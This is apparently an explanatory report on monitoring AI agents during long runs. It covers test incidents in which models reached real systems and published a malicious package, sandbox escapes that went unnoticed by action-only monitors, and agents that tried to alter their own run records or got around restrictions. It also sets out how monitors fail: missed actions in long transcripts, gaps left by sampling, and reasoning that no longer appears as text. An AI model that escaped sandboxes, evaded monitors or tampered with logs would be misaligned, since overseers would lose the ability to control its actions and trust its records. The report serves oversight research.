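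Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it discovered the real company. If the run had ended at 1,000 actions, it would have failed harmlessly. The research model was still running when its target machine shut down, as scheduled, after 24 hours. The model went looking for the missing target and ended up on the internet.

Mythos 5 chose its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions, so it didn't go wrong because it forgot something late in the run. It didn't publish its first malicious package until around action 1,400, and the plan would have failed if the model had been less persistent.

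The model's judgement also got worse as the run went on. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it chose its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. The rate rose again to about 40% after the model's second compaction, so summarising the record may sometimes help a model reconsider.

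The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit, but the command didn't work because of another set-up error. It tried to quit seven more times over the rest of the run.

Giving models a reliable way to quit may therefore be one of the easier remedies. Anthropic replayed the research model's run but added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

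A longer run also gives a model more chances to stop. When Anthropic replayed the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance, about 94% of runs would stop within 500 actions. But if a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

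Anthropic doesn't report how long its harmless runs were, so we can't tell from these seven runs how much more dangerous long runs are than short ones. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Still, it is extending its alignment tests to runs of thousands of turns and to tasks that can't be completed.

There is some evidence that training can reduce the attempts themselves, which is what Mowshowitz wanted. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In separate tests, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The newer models did severe harm only after saying, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave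 in a real system.

Anthropic also admitted a mistake in training Mythos 5. It had trained one version with exercises that teach a model to respect limits and another without them. It released the version trained without the exercises, largely because employees found it much more usable. At the time, the two versions had scored similarly on its alignment tests.

### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

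Some employees worry that their companies will make more compromises like this. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would put profits first.

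The report gives no figures for how widespread these views are, and its sources are anonymous. But concern had been growing for months. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cited a source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling safely.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

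Staff are also debating whether to restrict future models to internal use. This would keep them away from criminals, but it wouldn't have prevented the incidents described here, which all happened during companies' own tests or internal use. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Companies already rely on models that the public can't use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. If companies keep their strongest models internal, gradual deployment stops at its first stage, and outsiders will depend on the companies to report what goes wrong.

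## Monitoring a research run of 13 million tokens

Someone who comes back to a run after several days has to work out what the agent did, and the record is usually far too long to read. In *Transect* (2026), Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues describe an open-source tool that AISI has built to help with this. They tried it on a run in which an AI agent generated almost 13 million tokens while researching and writing a scientific paper.

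### How the agent spent its tokens

The run came from CRUX, a project that gives an agent the research question behind a finished but unpublished paper and asks it to write its own paper. In this run, the question was about models that classify data in tables, which can become less accurate when new data differ from the old. The agent had to find a way to detect harmful changes in the data without raising alarms over harmless ones.

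The agent used Claude Opus 4.7. It handed most of the work to sub-agents (helpers it started for particular jobs), which generated 89% of the tokens. The main agent's record was compacted eight times. A person was available by chat to solve practical problems, such as missing permissions. They sent 57 messages but didn't direct the research.

Transect lays out such a run on a timeline, with one position for each of the main agent's 580 outputs. Ordinary software fills in facts already in the record, such as when a sub-agent started. A language model then reads each output and labels it, for example as "debugging" or "writing up". A reviewer can follow any label back to the original text and check it.

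The timeline showed a long opening in which the agent mostly sorted out tools and permissions. After that it alternated between building tests and running them, and it finished with a long stretch of writing. Only two of the 580 outputs counted as forming hypotheses. The next table shows where most of the tokens went, and how few went on ideas. (The shares are of 14.5 million "new-work" tokens, a different count from the 13 million generated.)

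| Activity | Tokens | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewing its own manuscript | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Thinking of solutions | 22,000 | 0.2% |

The agent spent almost 500 times as many tokens on writing and reviewing its paper as on thinking of solutions. Even so, Pilditch and colleagues couldn't confirm 18 of the paper's 46 references in any of three public registries, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper. The 18 references may be real, but somebody would have to check them.

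The lack of hypotheses may be partly an effect of the labels. Each output gets only one label, so an idea that came up during debugging would count as debugging. Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. But CRUX's own assessment also found that its agents wrote papers with "extremely thorough negative findings rather than papers with new ideas".

This was one run, and nobody was looking for misconduct. But misconduct would be easy to overlook in a run this long, because an agent that spent 22,000 tokens on something it shouldn't be doing would also have used only 0.2% of the total.

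### How much depends on the analyst

Pilditch and colleagues worry that AI-assisted reading gives analysts too much freedom. An analyst chooses the model that does the labelling, the labels, whether to judge single actions or longer stretches, and how to analyse the results. With three reasonable options for each choice, there are 81 possible analyses. An analyst who tried a few and reported the most striking one could mislead readers without meaning to.

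Transect has analysts define the labels in advance and stores every prompt and response so that others can check the work. Pilditch and colleagues also had the model label each output five times, and it assigned the same research label all five times for 82% of outputs.

A model can be consistently wrong, however, and nobody compared its labels with human ones. The labelling model and the agent were both Opus 4.7, so the labelling model may have overlooked the same things as the agent. An expert could check the labels by independently labelling 100 of the main agent's outputs, chosen at random, which would take about 12 hours of reading. If the expert agreed with 90 of the model's labels, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 83% and 94%.

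### Reading time and monitoring cost

Thirteen million tokens is about 9.75 million words, which would take 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks, to read at 250 words a minute. Much of the text probably repeats, since so much of it is successive drafts and reviews of one paper. If half of it does, skipping the repeated text would reduce the reading time to 325 hours. Reading only what the main agent wrote would take about 72 hours, but would leave out most of the work.

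The usual alternative is to have one AI agent monitor another, as AISI explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The cost depends a lot on how often the monitor rereads text.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps of 1,000 tokens each. A monitor that reads each step once reads 1 million tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole run after every step reads 1,000 tokens after the first step, 2,000 after the second, and so on. The total is

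1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 1,000 × 500,500 ≈ 500 million tokens

Doubling the length of the run doubles the cost of the first monitor and quadruples the cost of the second. The next table uses GPT-6.2 Astra's input prices ($8 per million tokens, or $0.40 if cached) and leaves out the cost of the monitor's output.

| When the monitor reads | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
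| Each step once | 1 million | $8 | $8 |
| The whole run, every 10 steps | 51 million | $404 | $28 |
| The whole run, every step | 501 million | $4,004 | $208 |

Caching cuts the cost of constant rereading by about 95%, to $208, but that is still roughly twice the cost of 1,000 steps for the 24-hour agent in the first section. Rereading every 10 steps is much cheaper, though the agent can take up to nine steps before the monitor checks again.

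Caching doesn't remove any text, so the whole run still has to fit in the monitor's context window. At 13 million tokens, the run is more than 12 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's window. Reading each step once avoids this limit but misses harm spread over several actions, as Chen, Joshi and colleagues point out in *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*.

A company can also save money by using a cheaper monitor. In *AutoRAS* (2026), several models looked for nine kinds of failure in 100 runs, and people checked each model's 900 answers. GPT-4o-mini was right 94.9% of the time and cost $0.31, while GPT-5.4 was right 96.4% of the time and cost $4.89. The more expensive model made about 14 fewer mistakes for about 16 times the price. But these runs were attempts at exam-style questions, so the result may not hold for a subtle problem in days of work.

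### What summaries and samples miss

A monitor can avoid rereading a run by working from a summary. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues had a model read each run once and write a factual account of it, called a ledger. The model wasn't told which rules the ledger would be used to check. A second model then checked each rule using only the ledger.

Checking eight rules took 240,000 tokens per run when rereading the run each time, and 45,000 to 50,000 with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it. The ledger took slightly more tokens than rereading for a single rule, but fewer for two or more.

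The ledgers also made the checks more accurate in some cases. For example, a small model checked for violations of a rule that banned emails to anyone the user hadn't mentioned. It scored 0.84 with the ledger and 0.59 with the full run, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

However, the ledgers could leave out evidence from long tool outputs and message contents. They also failed when they didn't record who took an action. On rules that involved counting orders or adding up payments, a larger model did better by reading the full run.

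These runs had a median length of about 28,000 tokens, so the CRUX run was over 450 times as long. No model could read a run that long at once to write its ledger, so a model would have to work in sections and could miss connections between them. Updating a summary too often is expensive. Rewriting a 5,000-token summary after each of 1,000 steps would cost $200 in output at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, while rewriting it every 100 steps would cost $2.

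Sampling takes even less work, but it is reliable only for things that happen often. Suppose a reviewer reads 10 random steps out of 1,000. If the agent spent 100 steps on the wrong task, the reviewer has a 65% chance of seeing at least one of them. If it deleted a database in a single step, the reviewer has a 1% chance of seeing that step. Random samples are therefore better for estimating how an agent spends its time than for finding a rare disaster. A reviewer can improve the odds by also reading all the riskiest actions, if someone has correctly predicted which actions those are.

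### Monitors get worse as transcripts get longer

A monitor that reads an entire long transcript can still miss a dangerous action in it. *Classifier Context Rot* tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on transcripts in which a coding agent took a subtly dangerous action. The models missed the action 2 to 30 times more often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless work than when it appeared on its own.

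A monitor that misses 2% of dangerous actions in short tests could therefore miss between 4% and 60% in a long run. Repeating the monitor's instructions at intervals through the transcript reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Most of a multi-day run would come after the first 800,000 tokens, so the miss rate may be even higher.

Length can also cause false alarms. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones when transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens. This evidence is weaker because the transcripts all came from one bank-transfer task and the researchers had lengthened them artificially.

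When a run has clearly gone wrong, someone still has to find the step that caused the failure. On one benchmark, the method in *DeFA* (2026) identified the exact step 52.7% of the time, more often than any method it was compared with. Its accuracy fell to 17.2% in the longest runs, which had 33 to 130 steps. Even those runs are much shorter than the CRUX agent's, which had 580 outputs.

Monitors often perform better when they see less of an agent's reasoning and actions, according to *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* Anthropic saw the same effect when it hid Mythos 5's reasoning from a monitor.

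Telling the monitor what to look for may help more. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested whether nine models would notice that an assistant had given one customer another customer's data. In the most obvious cases, where the answer was the wrong kind of information, telling the models what to check raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%.

However, a monitor that is asked a narrow question can miss nearly all the leaks outside it. In another test, Xu had monitors compare two runs of the same request. When they compared only the field where a leak was expected, they caught 99.7% of leaks there but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic.

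These were older models and short exchanges, but the same trade-off probably applies to long runs. A company could use narrow checks for known failures and a broad check on a small share of runs to look for new ones. If the broad check raised false alarms at anything like Xu's rate, using it on every run would overwhelm the people reviewing the results.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

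In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most capable model, and it read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. It had reviewed tens of millions of interactions, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. That article calls the monitoring real-time, but IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) explains that the monitor reviewed interactions after sessions ended.

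The monitor sorted its findings by severity, and serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes of the session's end. This sorting is essential at OpenAI's scale because a false-alarm rate of 1% across 10 million sessions would flag 100,000 harmless sessions, far too many for people to examine closely.

OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The remaining 0.1%, which would be 10,000 sessions out of 10 million, came mostly from custom or local set-ups that OpenAI was working to cover.

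The monitor found agents that were too eager to get around restrictions to finish a task, but no sabotage or scheming. It also caught everything that employees had reported on their own. That is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

If a company uses its best model as the monitor, that model may be monitoring itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists collusion between a monitor and the monitored model as one way monitoring can fail. OpenAI reduces this risk by checking sessions with several models, including older ones. An older model is less likely to share the newest model's tendencies, but it may also be worse at interpreting what that model is doing.

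### What is a review worth after several days?

Waiting 30 minutes to review a short coding session is reasonable. For a long run, the length of the run matters much more than that delay, because the review doesn't start until the agent has finished. The next table assumes that an unwanted action is equally likely at any point in a run and that the review comes 30 minutes after the end.

| Length of run | Average wait for review | Longest wait |
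|---|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 35 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12.5 hours | 24.5 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 19 days | 9.5 days | 19 days |

A late review still lets the company undo reversible changes, warn anyone affected and train the next model to behave better, but it can't prevent harm during the run.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes the break-in at Hugging Face as a multi-day operation, so a review at the end would have come too late to stop it. The paper also reports that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May, and that independent researchers discovered this only recently. The March monitor may never have covered those agents, in which case the 30-minute target would not have helped.

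Any review after the fact also depends on an accurate record. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents tried to alter the records of their own runs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The agents' reasoning remained readable in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in altering it. Storing the record where the agent can't reach it would be safer.

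The simplest improvement is to review a long run in parts. If a monitor read each hour's record within 30 minutes of the hour ending, the average wait between an action and its review would be at most one hour, however long the run. This wouldn't require much more reading, but the monitor would need a summary of earlier hours to notice anything that developed slowly.

An even stricter approach is to check every action before it runs, as in Claude Code's auto mode and the system in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026). At two seconds per check, this would add about 1.6 hours to the 24-hour agent's run of 2,850 steps, while having a person approve each step would add 10 days. The monitor would also need very few false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of steps, it would stop the agent about 28 times a day.

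After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that can stop a run partway through. By October, AISI had also added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls to its own tests, and was able to resume most of them.

### When the reasoning is no longer on the page

In early 2025, longer reasoning seemed good for oversight. Kidd argued that the extra work appeared in text, where people or other models could check it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* supported this, finding that longer visible reasoning was typically easier to monitor and that monitors which read the reasoning did better than those which saw only actions.

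*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that training could make visible reasoning less informative in several ways. For example, if a company rewards a model for answers that look good, the model may also learn to write reasoning that looks good, whether or not it reflects how the model reached the answer.

In May 2026, AISI published a broader warning, *Loss of Oversight*. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations, identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse, and concluded that its current foundations are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. Newer methods, such as examining a model's internal computations, weren't yet good enough to replace them.

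AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems. The experts disagreed on important points, including whether companies will switch to models that reason internally, without any text, and whether it would be enough to monitor an agent's actions and block the dangerous ones.

By December, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated", according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

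One of these is how much a model has to write down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model that AISI tested had solved problems longer than about 6 minutes this way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also acknowledged that their newer models are harder to monitor.

In September, outside safety researchers had noticed something similar, saying that Astra reasoned less in visible text than earlier models (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 warning, which asked developers to report such changes.

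Models are also gaining control over what they write. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated their lack of control as reassuring. AISI's December tests found that recent models were better at leaving out particular content when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so the tests don't show how often models leave out content in normal use.

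OpenAI's November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), suggests that these trends will continue. Wang, Low and colleagues found that models which predict text better, and some with newer architectures, can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. They call these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through visible reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

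Long runs may keep some of their advantage for monitoring. AISI expects monitoring to remain useful when misbehaviour needs long reasoning, and a plan carried out over days probably needs more thought than a model can manage without writing. An agent on a long run also has to save notes and summaries, which people can read as long as agents keep them in ordinary text. But most of a long run consists of small decisions, and a model may be able to make many of them without writing out its reasoning, because they need less than 40 minutes of a good student's thinking.

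If the reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on actions. AISI tested this kind of monitoring by having models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The model refused to try in 64% of its runs and escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. Even so, the result suggests that monitoring actions alone is not enough.

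Training might make models' reasoning more useful to monitors again, at least in part. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and it helped in every case. Training a model against a monitor could teach it to hide things, but this method doesn't do that. It is not yet known whether the method would work as well on the largest models, or whether its effects would last through further training.

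Other proposals focus on disclosure. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every leading company to publish how its models' ability to work without visible reasoning changes as they get better at predicting text, as OpenAI has done. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies for externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Such disclosures would be useful because, according to AISI's May report, companies don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so they could lose some oversight without noticing.
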